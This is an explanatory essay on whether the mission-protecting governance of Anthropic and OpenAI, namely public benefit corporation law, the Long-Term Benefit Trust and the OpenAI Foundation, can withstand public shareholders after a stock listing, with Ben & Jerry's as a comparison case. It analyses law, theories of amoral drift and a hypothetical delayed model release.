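# Whether frontier AI developers' missions can survive a stock market listing

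## Mission-bound AI companies and what going public changes in law

OpenAI and Anthropic are American for-profit companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Both have outside investors, but a body that does not answer to those investors chooses most or all of each company's board of directors, so that a public mission can come ahead of profit when the two conflict. Until late 2026, these arrangements had operated only under private ownership, where investors could negotiate terms before investing. After a stock market listing, members of the public can buy shares without negotiating terms, and they depend on disclosure and the rights that the law gives every shareholder.

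A company goes public, or lists, when it sells shares to the general public for the first time and those shares begin to trade on an exchange. This first sale is called an initial public offering (IPO). In the United States, the company must first file a Form S-1 with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The form describes the company's business, finances, governance and risks. "Public" here refers to stock market investors, not the state.

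### Who has listed and who has not

As of early December 2026, Anthropic is a listed company and OpenAI is not. Anthropic sent the SEC a confidential draft in June and filed the public version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83, above its proposed range of $70 to $78. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. Trading began on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The next day, Anthropic (2026) announced that the offering had closed. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company.

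The previous record for money raised in an IPO was about $75 billion, set in June 2026 by SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI business. Google has been publicly traded since 2004.

OpenAI has so far filed only a confidential draft of its IPO paperwork, which it submitted in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential draft lets the SEC review the document before investors see it, so outsiders cannot yet read the terms on which OpenAI would sell shares to the public. Filing a draft does not commit the company to anything; Anthropic described its own as giving it "the option to go public". In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a technology conference that he expected the company to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

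### The missions and the case for a guardian

Anthropic's stated mission is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, "for the long-term benefit of humanity", and its charter names this as the company's public benefit. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

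Both missions are broad enough to be compatible with making money most of the time. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, that the real test comes if the public benefit turns out to be costly. Her example was safety guardrails. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models have become more careful about dangerous questions, and a competitor whose model will answer anything may tempt the companies to loosen those guardrails. Somebody then has to decide how much business to give up for the mission. If investors elect all the directors, that decision falls to people who owe their seats to the investors who would bear the cost.

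Frontier AI developers cannot protect their missions by doing without investors, because the technology is too expensive. Anthropic's leases and other contracts commit it to paying $900 billion for computing capacity and related facilities, Ortutay reported. About $70 billion of that falls due within a year, and the company does not make a profit by standard accounting rules. Companies can also promise to keep to their missions. Google gave its motto "Don't Be Evil" a prominent place in its 2004 prospectus, but the motto had no legal force, and critics have since accused the company of abandoning it.

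Some AI companies therefore have a mission guardian, a person or body that has power over the company, is not chosen by its investors, and may put the mission ahead of profit. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company who elect a majority of its directors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints the directors of the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Both guardians work mainly through the board, so what they can achieve depends heavily on what the law lets a board do.

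### Boards, duties and votes

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are both Delaware corporations. Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, the board manages the company's business or directs those who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation (its charter) provides otherwise. Shareholders elect directors and must consent to some major transactions, but they do not run the company, and neither does a guardian whose power is to elect directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the Trust cannot settle everyday decisions and, if it disagrees with them, has to go to the trouble of removing directors.

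Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully for the company and for those the law tells them to serve. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, they owe these duties to the corporation and its stockholders, according to Delaware Corporate Law's *The Delaware Way*, a page published by the state. The duty of loyalty bars directors from using their position for private gain, and the duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. If they meet both duties, courts defer to their decision under the business judgment rule, without judging whether it was wise.

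This leaves an ordinary board considerable discretion. It can fund safety research or turn away a lucrative customer on the ground that a trusted company earns more in the long run. It has less discretion when it can't give such a reason, most clearly in a sale of the company. Gadinis used Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter as an illustration. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, in Gadinis's view refusing his offer would have breached their fiduciary duties, because it was far more than their advisers believed the company was worth. That is a strong claim, since Delaware boards may reject bids they consider too low. But an ordinary board has to connect its reasons to the shareholders, and an objection to the buyer's fitness to oversee public debate concerns the public.

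Voting rights are separate from duties. In the simplest companies, every share carries one vote, so whoever owns most of the company controls it. Multi-class shares separate control from ownership by carrying different voting rights. Anthropic has several classes, including a founders' share with 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. On the day the IPO closed, Anthropic reported selling about $26 billion of another class, without ordinary voting rights, to seven companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

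US exchanges treat a listed company as a "controlled company" when one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors, and they excuse it from some rules on board independence. Nasdaq, for example, doesn't require a controlled company to have a majority of independent directors, though it still requires an independent audit committee. Anthropic said in its S-1 that it qualifies as a controlled company.

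### The rules for public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI Group are also public benefit corporations, or PBCs. A PBC is a for-profit company and can list, pay dividends and enrich its founders like any other. Ordinary Delaware corporate law applies to it except where the Delaware Code's short *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter adds to or changes the rules. Few PBCs have listed. Ortutay's examples are the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems, all far smaller than either AI developer.

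Section 362 sets the basic obligation. The charter must identify at least one specific public benefit, which the statute defines as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders as stockholders. Those who manage the company must then balance three things:

- the stockholders' financial interests;
- the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects;
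- the public benefit named in the charter.

The statute requires a PBC's directors to "balance" three interests but doesn't rank or weight them, so directors have no general duty to put the mission first. A board that gives the mission a great deal of weight complies, and a board that gives it little weight probably does too, provided it has actually weighed all three. The directors' duty is the same no matter who elected them. The bodies that guard the mission at OpenAI and Anthropic are additions that the companies designed themselves.

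Section 365 repeats the balancing duty for directors and protects them when they carry it out. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested (the director has no personal conflict of interest) and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors of ordinary companies get similar deference, but section 365 extends it to decisions that openly cost shareholders money. A PBC board in Twitter's position could have weighed the public's interest against Musk's price and had the same protection whether it refused the offer or accepted it.

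Two further clauses of section 365 make the balancing duty harder to enforce against directors. Owning company stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest over how to balance, so a founder with a large shareholding can still count as disinterested. Where there is no conflict, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under the two provisions that govern whether a company may limit its directors' liability for damages and cover their legal costs, unless the company's charter says it does. Without such a charter provision, directors who balance badly but honestly face little personal financial risk.

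The people whom the mission is supposed to benefit, who for an AI developer include humanity at large, cannot sue to enforce it. Under section 365, directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, and under section 367 the plaintiffs in a private PBC must own, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares on the day they sue. Once the shares trade on a national exchange, they need either 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

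For a very large company, listing greatly reduces the holding that shareholders need in order to sue. The $2 million threshold applies to any listed PBC worth more than $100 million, because it is then lower than 2%. In May 2026, when Anthropic was still private, a funding round valued it at $965 billion. A 2% holding was then worth roughly $19 billion, which only a handful of founders and major investors could hope to reach. At the November offering price of $83, a $2 million holding comes to 24,097 shares, so a hundred people with 241 shares each, worth about $20,000 per person, could sue together. OpenAI, as a private company, remains under the 2% rule.

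Some limits still apply after the listing. Stockholders who sue on the company's behalf must generally have held shares at the time of the conduct they complain of, so someone who first bought on 19 November could not bring such a suit over a decision from the summer. The protective standard in section 365 is the same for listed and private companies, so a case is just as hard to win after listing, even though it is easier to bring. The threshold is also based on shares held, not influence. The Trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, but its voting power rests on a single share with no economic rights, and it could not meet the threshold with that share. A shareholder who thinks the company has sacrificed too much profit can invoke the balancing duty as readily as one who thinks it has neglected the mission.

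The remaining safeguard is section 366, which requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The report must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The law does not require the company to publish the report or have an outsider check it, although the charter or bylaws may require both.

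PBC status is not permanent either. The subchapter requires no special vote to give it up, so the ordinary rules for amending a charter apply. The board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting shares approve it, unless the company's charter requires more. How durable the commitment is therefore depends heavily on who holds those votes.

### What a listing adds

Most of the new duties come from federal securities law and the rules of the exchange, and they apply to PBCs and ordinary companies alike. The most visible is regular reporting. A listed company must publish an annual report with independently audited accounts, interim reports, and prompt notices of major events such as a change of chief executive. The chief executive and the chief financial officer must personally certify the annual and interim reports. The auditors check the finances against accounting standards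 that the company did not write, whereas the board chooses the standards used to assess the mission in the PBC statement.

The reports carry weight because investors can sue over misleading statements. Those who bought shares in an IPO can sue if the registration statement contained a material falsehood or omitted required material information, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, they generally must show intent or recklessness. Securities fraud law also covers private companies, but a listed company has far more buyers who might sue and a market price from which to calculate their losses. Companies respond by disclosing risks at length. Anthropic's registration statement contained more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, including "existential risks to humanity"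 from advanced AI and the difficulty that voting shareholders may have in replacing directors. The SEC reviews such documents for disclosure but does not endorse the shares or the company's governance.

Listing makes shareholder votes more formal. Delaware companies hold annual meetings whether or not they are listed, but a listed company must also send shareholders a detailed statement about the director candidates, executive pay and any other business up for a vote. For decades, SEC rules have let shareholders who meet fairly modest ownership requirements put their own proposals on the company's ballot. Most such proposals are advisory, so a board can lawfully ignore them even if they pass. How much these votes can decide depends on the company's share classes.

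Going public also means that a company learns what investors think it is worth every trading day, rather than every few months or years when it raises money. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day, which valued the company at about $2 trillion, and closed at $97.17, or roughly $1.75 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Employees also follow the share price closely, since a listing lets them begin to sell their vested stock. The mission may affect the price too. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the shares.

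Finally, anyone can buy listed shares without the company's permission. An activist investor buys a stake and campaigns for changes such as lower costs, new directors or a sale, and can nominate rival candidates for the board if the existing directors refuse. A would-be acquirer can bypass the board and offer to buy shares directly from their owners. Investors who pass 5% of a voting class must disclose their holding, so a company usually has some warning. Activist campaigns and takeovers both depend on enough votes being for sale. At Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every voting share on the Nasdaq would still hold less than half of the general vote.

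## The argument that public shareholders undermine mission control

Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders, and a trust they do not control picks most of the directors. Many observers still expect the listing to change how the company behaves. The reasoning behind that expectation has five steps:

1. A private company has a small number of investors, who know the business well and negotiate a contract before they pay.
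2. Such investors can accept a guardian who may overrule them, because they can ask for something in return, such as a veto, a board seat or a lower price.
3. A listed company has a great many shareholders, who cannot negotiate the terms on which they buy. They depend on disclosure, on directors who answer to them, and on rights they can enforce.
4. A mission guardian denies them part of this, above all the directors who answer to them.
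5. After a listing, pressure therefore builds to weaken the guardian.

Anthropic's private investors struck a bargain of this kind. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a charter provision under which certain board decisions could require either the consent of one director, apparently chosen by investors, or the votes of 61% of the board. The Trust's appointees held four of the seven seats, or 57%, just short of that threshold. A private agreement between the company and its investors listed the decisions covered. Small investors who buy shares on the Nasdaq do not negotiate such terms.

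Pressure on a guardian can succeed if the company rewrites the rules that give the guardian its power, or if the guardian keeps its powers but stops using them. The second is harder for outsiders to detect, because an amended charter is public but a decision not to use a veto may never become known.

The fear that a listing erodes a company's mission is older than the AI companies. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales called this erosion "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, defines it as "the tendency of public companies to shed prosocial commitments over time". A prosocial commitment is one that gives up some profit for the good of others.

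RealClearMarkets' opinion article *Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (2026) applies the argument most bluntly to an AI developer. It says mission-driven companies often struggle on the stock market because "their objectives are not easily reducible to quarterly earnings", and it calls the Trust "explicitly designed to blunt shareholder influence and shield management from near-term accountability". In NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), critics made the milder point that the listing would test the company's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said just before he rang the opening bell on the first day of trading that an obsession with safety had been in the company "from the start". That may be true, but it describes the founders' attitude, and a guardian exists partly in case the founders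 leave or change their minds.

### One delayed model

Suppose a listed AI developer, a PBC with a guardian, has finished a model that should bring in $5 billion over the next six months. Late testing uncovers a serious safety problem, and the board, most of whose members the guardian chose, postpones the release by six months. Sharma (2026) considered this kind of case in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, writing that the filing shows who can pause a release and that investors should test "whether that authority survives a missed revenue target".

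A private developer could postpone a model quietly. Its main investors would hear about the delay, probably in confidence, but customers might never know. A listed developer publishes its revenue every quarter, so any lost revenue would show within months and analysts would ask about it. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* notes that AI companies preparing to list must also produce forecasts and credible performance indicators, which outsiders can use to measure the shortfall. The board would then have to defend the delay to people who have not seen the test results, and a full explanation might frighten customers or help someone misuse the model. Directors who expect this may choose a shorter delay, or release the model with some features switched off.

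Shareholders could sue a developer for delaying a model over safety concerns, but they would probably lose. Fried and Reiter point out that a PBC's directors may lawfully give profit a weight of 20% and the other two interests 40% each, and they found no Delaware case law on how to balance the three. A suit over the company's earlier statements is more dangerous. If executives said in January that the model was on course for March, while testers were already reporting trouble, people who bought shares between that statement and the news of the delay can claim that the company misled them. The PBC statute doesn't protect the company from this claim, which concerns what it said, not how the board weighed profit against safety. The developer can protect itself without harming the mission by promising less about release dates. But it could also discourage testers from putting their doubts in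 writing, which would harm the mission.

Suppose the share price falls by 10% when the news comes out. If the developer was worth $1 trillion, that is a loss of $100 billion in market value, or twenty times the postponed revenue. A fall that large would make sense if investors concluded that the guardian was likely to hold back later models as well. (They might instead decide that a model worth holding back must be extremely capable, and bid the price up.) A lower share price doesn't reduce the company's cash, but it matters because people respond to it, including the directors. According to Hart and Zingales, boards think they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, and so lean toward profit even when nobody is threatening to buy the company. The directors of a PBC have less reason to believe this, since the statute requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests with other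 interests.

If delaying a release cuts the share price by 10%, an engineer paid partly in shares who holds $2 million of them loses $200,000. If enough of her colleagues blame the board, some will accept offers from competitors. Directors who fear losing the people who could fix the problem behind the delay might release early to keep them. A listing makes employees' losses visible every day, but it also lets them sell. An engineer who has already sold half her shares can better afford to wait through a delay, or to resign over a release she considers reckless.

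Pressure from bidders and activists is the channel that Hart and Zingales worked out most fully. Say the shares have fallen from $100 to $90, and a bidder offers $100 a share and promises to release the model at once. A woman who owns 100 shares stands to gain $1,000. She thinks the delay is right and would gladly give up $1,000 to preserve it. But she is one of millions of shareholders, and her refusal will almost certainly not affect whether the bid succeeds, so she sells. Everyone who reasons as she does sells too, and the bid goes through even though most shareholders may have preferred the delay. A board that expects this releases the model first, to keep the share price up and deter the bidder. An activist can make the same threat more cheaply by asking shareholders for votes instead of buying the company.

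Hart and Zingales suggested that a founder could block such takeover bids with a mission clause in the charter, shares with unequal votes, or an entrenched board like that of a charitable foundation. Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted versions of these. Their theory, the best-developed account of why missions erode after a listing, therefore predicts much less erosion through takeovers at companies structured like these two.

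**The cost of new capital.** To raise $50 billion at a value of $1 trillion, the developer would have to issue new shares equal to 5% of those already outstanding. If a single delay cut its value by 10%, the figure would rise only to 5.6%. If investors distrusted the guardian itself and applied a lasting discount of 30%, it would rise to 7.1%, and the company would face that extra dilution each time it sold shares. At some point its executives would notice that weakening the guardian was the cheapest way to raise money.

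Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that if OpenAI's structure stood in the way of an IPO at a reasonable valuation, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the state attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement that governs its restructuring. In that case the guardian would lose power before the public had bought any shares. How soon a company faces this pressure depends on how much cash it has. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the IPO and its commitments to buy computing power at several times that amount.

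A guardian who controls the board, together with founders who hold half the votes, is well placed to resist activist shareholders and takeover bidders. They can do little about engineers who leave or investors who will pay only a low price for new shares, because those people can put pressure on the company without a vote.

### Guardians who do too little

Most writers who doubt that guardians can protect an AI company's mission expect the guardians to give in. Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, was the first to apply the idea of amoral drift to AI companies, in a 2023 *Harvard Business Review* article. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, he argued that OpenAI needs so much cash that even creative governance structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He thought that good corporate governance could help for a while but that governments would have to take on the job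 of AI safety.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains the same weakness by looking at people who are paid in shares. Start-ups have little cash, so they give shares to employees and sometimes to suppliers. An engineer on a plain salary, or a supplier waiting for payment, would like the company to be stable, but once they own shares, they gain from risky strategies that might make it enormously valuable. At an AI developer they are also very hard to replace, because skilled researchers and computing power are scarce. The chapter calls such people and firms "superstakeholders". Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when employees and Microsoft forced the board to take back the chief executive it had just fired. The chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened inside the company, but concludes that AI developers may have "solved for the wrong variable"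 by guarding against shareholders.

This conclusion complicates the argument about listing, because OpenAI was private in 2023 and had no dispersed shareholders. If employees and suppliers can defeat a mission's guardian in a private company, then some of the loss of mission control that people expect from a listing will happen without one. A study that looked only at listed companies would wrongly attribute that loss to the listing.

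The chapter also points out that enforcement is lopsided. Anthropic's advisers have said that the company, and groups of stockholders who have held enough stock for long enough, can sue to enforce the terms of the Trust. Stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money, but they are unlikely to sue trustees who allow the release of a dangerous, profitable product. In the example of the delayed model, a guardian who lets the directors cut the delay from six months to two weeks has nothing to fear from anyone able to sue.

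The chapter's remedies concern pay rather than votes. A developer could grant employees more shares if it meets safety goals over three years. But whoever measures safety would then control everybody's pay, and some dangers may not appear until long after the three years end. A developer could also borrow from people who care about the mission and use the money to pay staff. The chapter's examples are bonds that the company need not repay if it meets its social goals, and low-interest loans that turn into shares if the founders abandon the mission. The obstacle is finding lenders, since a private company cannot easily raise money from the general public. A listed company can, so going public might make this remedy more practical.

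Levine-Schnur and Ofir (2025) are similarly pessimistic in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, though they start from a different concern. They regard large language models as infrastructure for public knowledge, and ask how a company's legal form affects the integrity of the knowledge it produces. The "trap" in their title concerns hybrids, companies that ostensibly combine a profit motive with commitments to the public. They write that directors appointed for the public's sake "typically lack shareholder backing or financial leverage, rendering their influence largely symbolic".

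Anthropic's Trust has no money to offer or withhold, but its power over most board seats is more than symbolic if the trustees are willing to use it. The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company it oversees. That stake gives it financial influence, but also a reason to want profits, since it can spend the proceeds on causes its directors favor.

### Guardians who do too much

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may give in, but they worry more that guardians will be too independent. They call guardians "agents without principals". An agent acts on behalf of a principal, who can normally reward or dismiss the agent. Investors can dismiss ordinary directors and tie their pay to profits, but they cannot dismiss a guardian, and nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to tie a guardian's pay to it. Guardians are therefore free to make expensive mistakes.

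In Fried and Reiter's theory, guardians fail only when they harm or endanger investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted, which the paper calls "double trouble". If guardians sacrifice profit and the mission gains, the arrangement has worked as its designers intended. Fried and Reiter name the risk of double trouble after Ben & Jerry's, whose independent directors tried to stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee and ended up with a settlement that lets those sales continue forever. They put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category because its attempt to remove Sam Altman left him in charge and most of the directors out of their jobs.

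The same could happen with the delayed model. The engineers who built it, frustrated by the board, might leave and rebuild it at a company with no guardian, which releases it without fixing the problem. The first company's shareholders would then have lost the revenue, and the public would still face the dangerous model. Fried and Reiter expect competitors to rush into whatever business a guarded company gives up even if no engineers leave, so they see little social benefit in having guardians at only one or two developers.

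How far guardians can go depends on whether investors can remove them. Fried and Reiter call guardians "fully insulated" if investors have no such power, as at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Anthropic's guardians are only "partly insulated", because a large enough majority of stockholders can end or change the Trust without the trustees' consent. The Trust's designers describe this power as "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They also said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful and commitment to the mission mattered more.

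Fried and Reiter expect the termination power to influence trustees mainly as a threat. Trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid decisions that a large majority of investors would strongly oppose. Fried and Reiter think that if humanity really were at risk, most investors would not want to remove the trustees, and those who did might hold back for fear of public criticism or government intervention. Investors would be most likely to use the power when the trustees seemed unreasonable.

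This is plausible for extreme cases. It is less reassuring for the delayed model, where the evidence of danger is probably ambiguous and the cost is certain. The guardian exists for situations in which people with money at stake judge a risk differently from people without it, and in those situations a sincere investor may think the guardian is unreasonable. Fried and Reiter concede that a power that stops guardians from doing too much also makes them more likely to do too little. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's guardians can push the company in a certain direction "but they can't go too far", though whether that limit is a merit depends on how far the company needs to be pushed.

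### How much three companies can show

The evidence for this theory comes from three companies, and Fried and Reiter acknowledge that there are no others. Both companies with fully insulated guardians suffered a public breakdown, while the one with partly insulated guardians has not. The pattern is striking, but two failures are too few to estimate how often such arrangements fail. Ben & Jerry's directors also settled their conflicts with the parent company in private for about twenty years before their breakdown, and labeling the arrangement "failed" overlooks that period.

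The sample excludes Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, which have mission-bound owners but no outside investors. It also excludes Hershey and Novo Nordisk, because the foundations that control them want them to make money. These exclusions make sense for studying severe conflict between guardians and investors, but they leave only companies where such conflict was likely from the start. The sample therefore provides little evidence about guardians in general.

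The claim of double trouble depends on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe. OpenAI's safety-minded directors lost their seats, but if they had kept quiet, they might have had no influence either, and Altman would still have been in charge. The paper also discloses that Fried was an expert witness in a private arbitration related to one of the conflicts it covers.

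Fried and Reiter list several possible reasons why Anthropic has avoided a breakdown, including its youth, the particular people in charge, the Trust's limited powers and the termination power, but they write "We don't know why." They are still confident that the termination power makes a breakdown much less likely. They base that confidence on reasoning about incentives, which may well be sound, rather than on evidence from the three cases.

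Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose fully insulated guardians in future. There is already a little support for this. Gioino reports from the paper that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati both left OpenAI to found AI companies, and neither adopted a guardian. They may have learned the lesson that Fried and Reiter draw, or they may simply have preferred, like most founders, not to appoint someone who could overrule them.

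The sample has a more basic gap as evidence about listing. When the paper appeared in May 2026, none of the three companies was a listed company with guardians in charge. Ben & Jerry's was a subsidiary of a listed parent, and the other two were private. Anthropic has fit that description only since 19 November.

Both theories use OpenAI's 2023 crisis as their main example. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* focuses on the reversal, in which employees and Microsoft overpowered the guardians, while Fried and Reiter focus on the firing, in which the guardians nearly wiped out the investors. The two readings are compatible, because guardians can have enough formal power to start a crisis but too little real power to win it. New directors who saw this happen may be much more timid, so a company could suffer from too much intervention and later from too little. Fried and Reiter doubt that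 OpenAI's present guardians will harm investors in the short run, but they expect the risk to rise over decades as unknown successors replace them.

### Why a listing might relieve the pressure

There are good reasons to doubt the argument's assumption that private investors put less pressure on a company's mission than public ones. Venture capitalists usually invest in stages, so a start-up needs more money from them every year or two. Gad Weiss, a legal scholar whose work Fried and Reiter cite, notes that they can use this leverage to push a company to prioritize safety less. If the delayed model belonged to a private developer with four months of cash left, its lead investor could make the next payment conditional on releasing it. A listed developer already has the money from its IPO, and a shareholder who dislikes the delay can sell their shares but cannot ask for that money back.

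Evidence about Anthropic from before its listing fits this reply. An article in RealClearMarkets cites Amodei's remark that "the pressure to survive economically while also keeping our values is just incredible" as a reason to worry about the IPO, but he made it while the company was private. In February 2026, also before the listing, Anthropic relaxed one of its safety policies. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Fried and Reiter cite, it had previously paused work on models that it might classify as dangerous, but said it would stop doing so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. Competition and the need for money seem to have been enough to put pressure on Anthropic's mission without a stock market listing.

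Supporters of the argument can fairly answer that a listed developer still needs money, so any relief from funding pressure lasts only until the cash runs out. A developer that has to sell more shares every year is in much the same position as a private company funded in stages, except that it depends on the market price instead of a lead investor.

Disclosure can also help a mission by giving the people who care about it information they need. *The LLM Public Offering* (2026), an article in the University of Washington law journal WJLTA, predicted that the first filing by a frontier developer would compel "a legally enforceable accounting" of how such companies operate and what risks they pose. Anthropic's filing partly bore this out. In May, Fried and Reiter could not say what majority could remove the Trust, because Anthropic had not revealed it. In October, the filing was public, and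 Mowshowitz concluded from it that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

The same filing also shows that documents written for investors are of limited use to everyone else. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic was trying to sound as much like a normal company as possible, and that it played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. A prospectus must disclose the risks to investors' money, but nothing obliges the company to say what evidence would make it hold back a model.

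Dispersed shareholders are also weak. A shareholder with 100 shares cannot stop a takeover by refusing to sell, and she has little reason to organize a campaign against the guardian. She learns of the delay only after it happens, while private investors with a board seat can object beforehand. But this weakness mostly affects voting, since lawyers can gather thousands of small shareholders into a single lawsuit and shareholders can sell without organizing at all.

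Finally, public buyers know in advance that a guardian exists, and they can refuse to buy or insist on a lower price. Those who bought into Anthropic's IPO paid more than the proposed price range. Any discount they demanded because of the Trust was too small to prevent a record offering. They may accept the mission, or they may expect the Trust never to oppose them.

### Observations that would settle more

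The best test of this argument would be a guardian's decision that costs the company money. The argument will look much weaker if a listed developer holds back a finished, profitable model and misses a revenue target as a result, but the guardian still has and uses the same powers a year later. It will look stronger if the board cuts the delay short after the share price falls or a group of engineers resigns. A sharp fall in the share price after the guardian's first real intervention would also suggest that IPO buyers had paid a high price because they never expected the guardian to intervene.

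Changes to the rules are easier to track. A lower majority for ending the Trust, fewer board seats for a guardian, or a narrower veto would support the argument if it followed investors' complaints or a disappointing valuation. Changes that a company makes in the months before an IPO also count, since its executives may weaken a guardian to please prospective investors. A request from OpenAI to the attorneys general of the kind Fried described would be a clear example.

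If a listed developer weakens its safety policy, the cause could be competition rather than the listing. Comparing it with a private rival over the same months helps distinguish the two. If Anthropic loosens its safeguards while OpenAI, still private, keeps similar ones in place, the listing becomes a more likely cause. If both loosen them together, or OpenAI does so first, the stock market probably isn't the main reason.

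The hardest outcome to interpret would be several years in which no guardian visibly overrules anyone. Directors might be taking the guardian's views into account before they decide, so it never needs to intervene, or the guardian might have given up. Telling these apart would require internal company records showing which releases the directors considered delaying, what the testers had told them, and whether anyone mentioned the share price.

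## Ben & Jerry's: an independent board inside a listed parent company

Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker from Vermont, has tried two ways of combining progressive politics with stock market money. From 1984 to 2000, its shares traded publicly while its founders kept control. Since 2000, it has belonged to a larger listed company, first Unilever and now Magnum, under an agreement that let most of its directors choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter say this second arrangement ended in "spectacular failure", and they named their theory of over-independent guardians after the company.

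### The company's own years on the market

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Burlington in 1978, and six years later they needed money for a new factory. Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, recounts that they resisted venture capital and offered shares only to Vermont residents. The offering raised $750,000. In 1988 the company adopted a three-part mission: to make the best product it could, give shareholders a reasonable return and contribute to the community.

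Two classes of shares kept the founders in control. Fried and Reiter point out that a controlling founder who enjoys supporting a cause bears only part of its cost. If he owns a fifth of the company, a campaign that reduces profit by $1 million costs him $200,000, and the other shareholders pay the rest. Vermont law allowed this. It requires directors to act in what they reasonably believe are the corporation's best interests. From 1998 it expressly let directors of listed companies consider employees, suppliers, customers and the state's economy, and whether the company might be better off independent.

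By 1999 Ben & Jerry's share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, and potential buyers were interested. Fried and Reiter write that the company was performing poorly "despite (or perhaps because of)" its mission. In 2000 Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought it for $326 million, according to Legal Newsline.

Ben & Jerry's was about as well defended against a takeover as a listed company can be, with founders in control and a permissive statute, but its board still approved the sale. Van den Hoek thinks that decision "sealed its fate" and argues that founders who want to keep a social mission need to keep control. At Ben & Jerry's, however, the founders' control protected the mission only while the people in charge were willing to put up with a low share price.

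### What Unilever agreed to in 2000

To win the deal, Unilever agreed to limit its power as owner. Its chief counsel, Ronald Soiefer, said the limits would last forever: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock." The remark appears in the Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the company's charity and independent directors filed in their lawsuit against Unilever and Magnum.

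Unilever owned every share but filled only two of the new board's eleven seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine belonged to "Class I" directors, who at first came from the old board. These directors elected their own successors by majority vote, and Unilever could remove one only if a majority of the Class I directors asked it to.

The board's powers were much narrower than its independence suggests. Ben & Jerry's became a close corporation, a form in which Vermont law lets the shareholders restrict the board as they see fit. The new board had only the powers that the agreement listed:

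- It had "primary responsibility" for preserving and enhancing the company's historical social mission. The governing documents set out eleven priorities, mostly concerning sustainability, support for nonprofits and cooperatives, philanthropy, and opposition to bovine growth hormone and genetically modified ingredients.
- It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing material or licensing the trademark, if a majority reasonably found the step inconsistent with the "Essential Integrity of the Brand".
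- It allocated the company's charitable giving, which Unilever had to continue for at least ten years. The payments outlasted that period, and by 2025 the Ben & Jerry's Foundation was receiving about $5 million a year.

Unilever kept control of everything else, including finance and operations. It also chose the chief executive, after consulting one or two directors, and the chief executive hired the staff.

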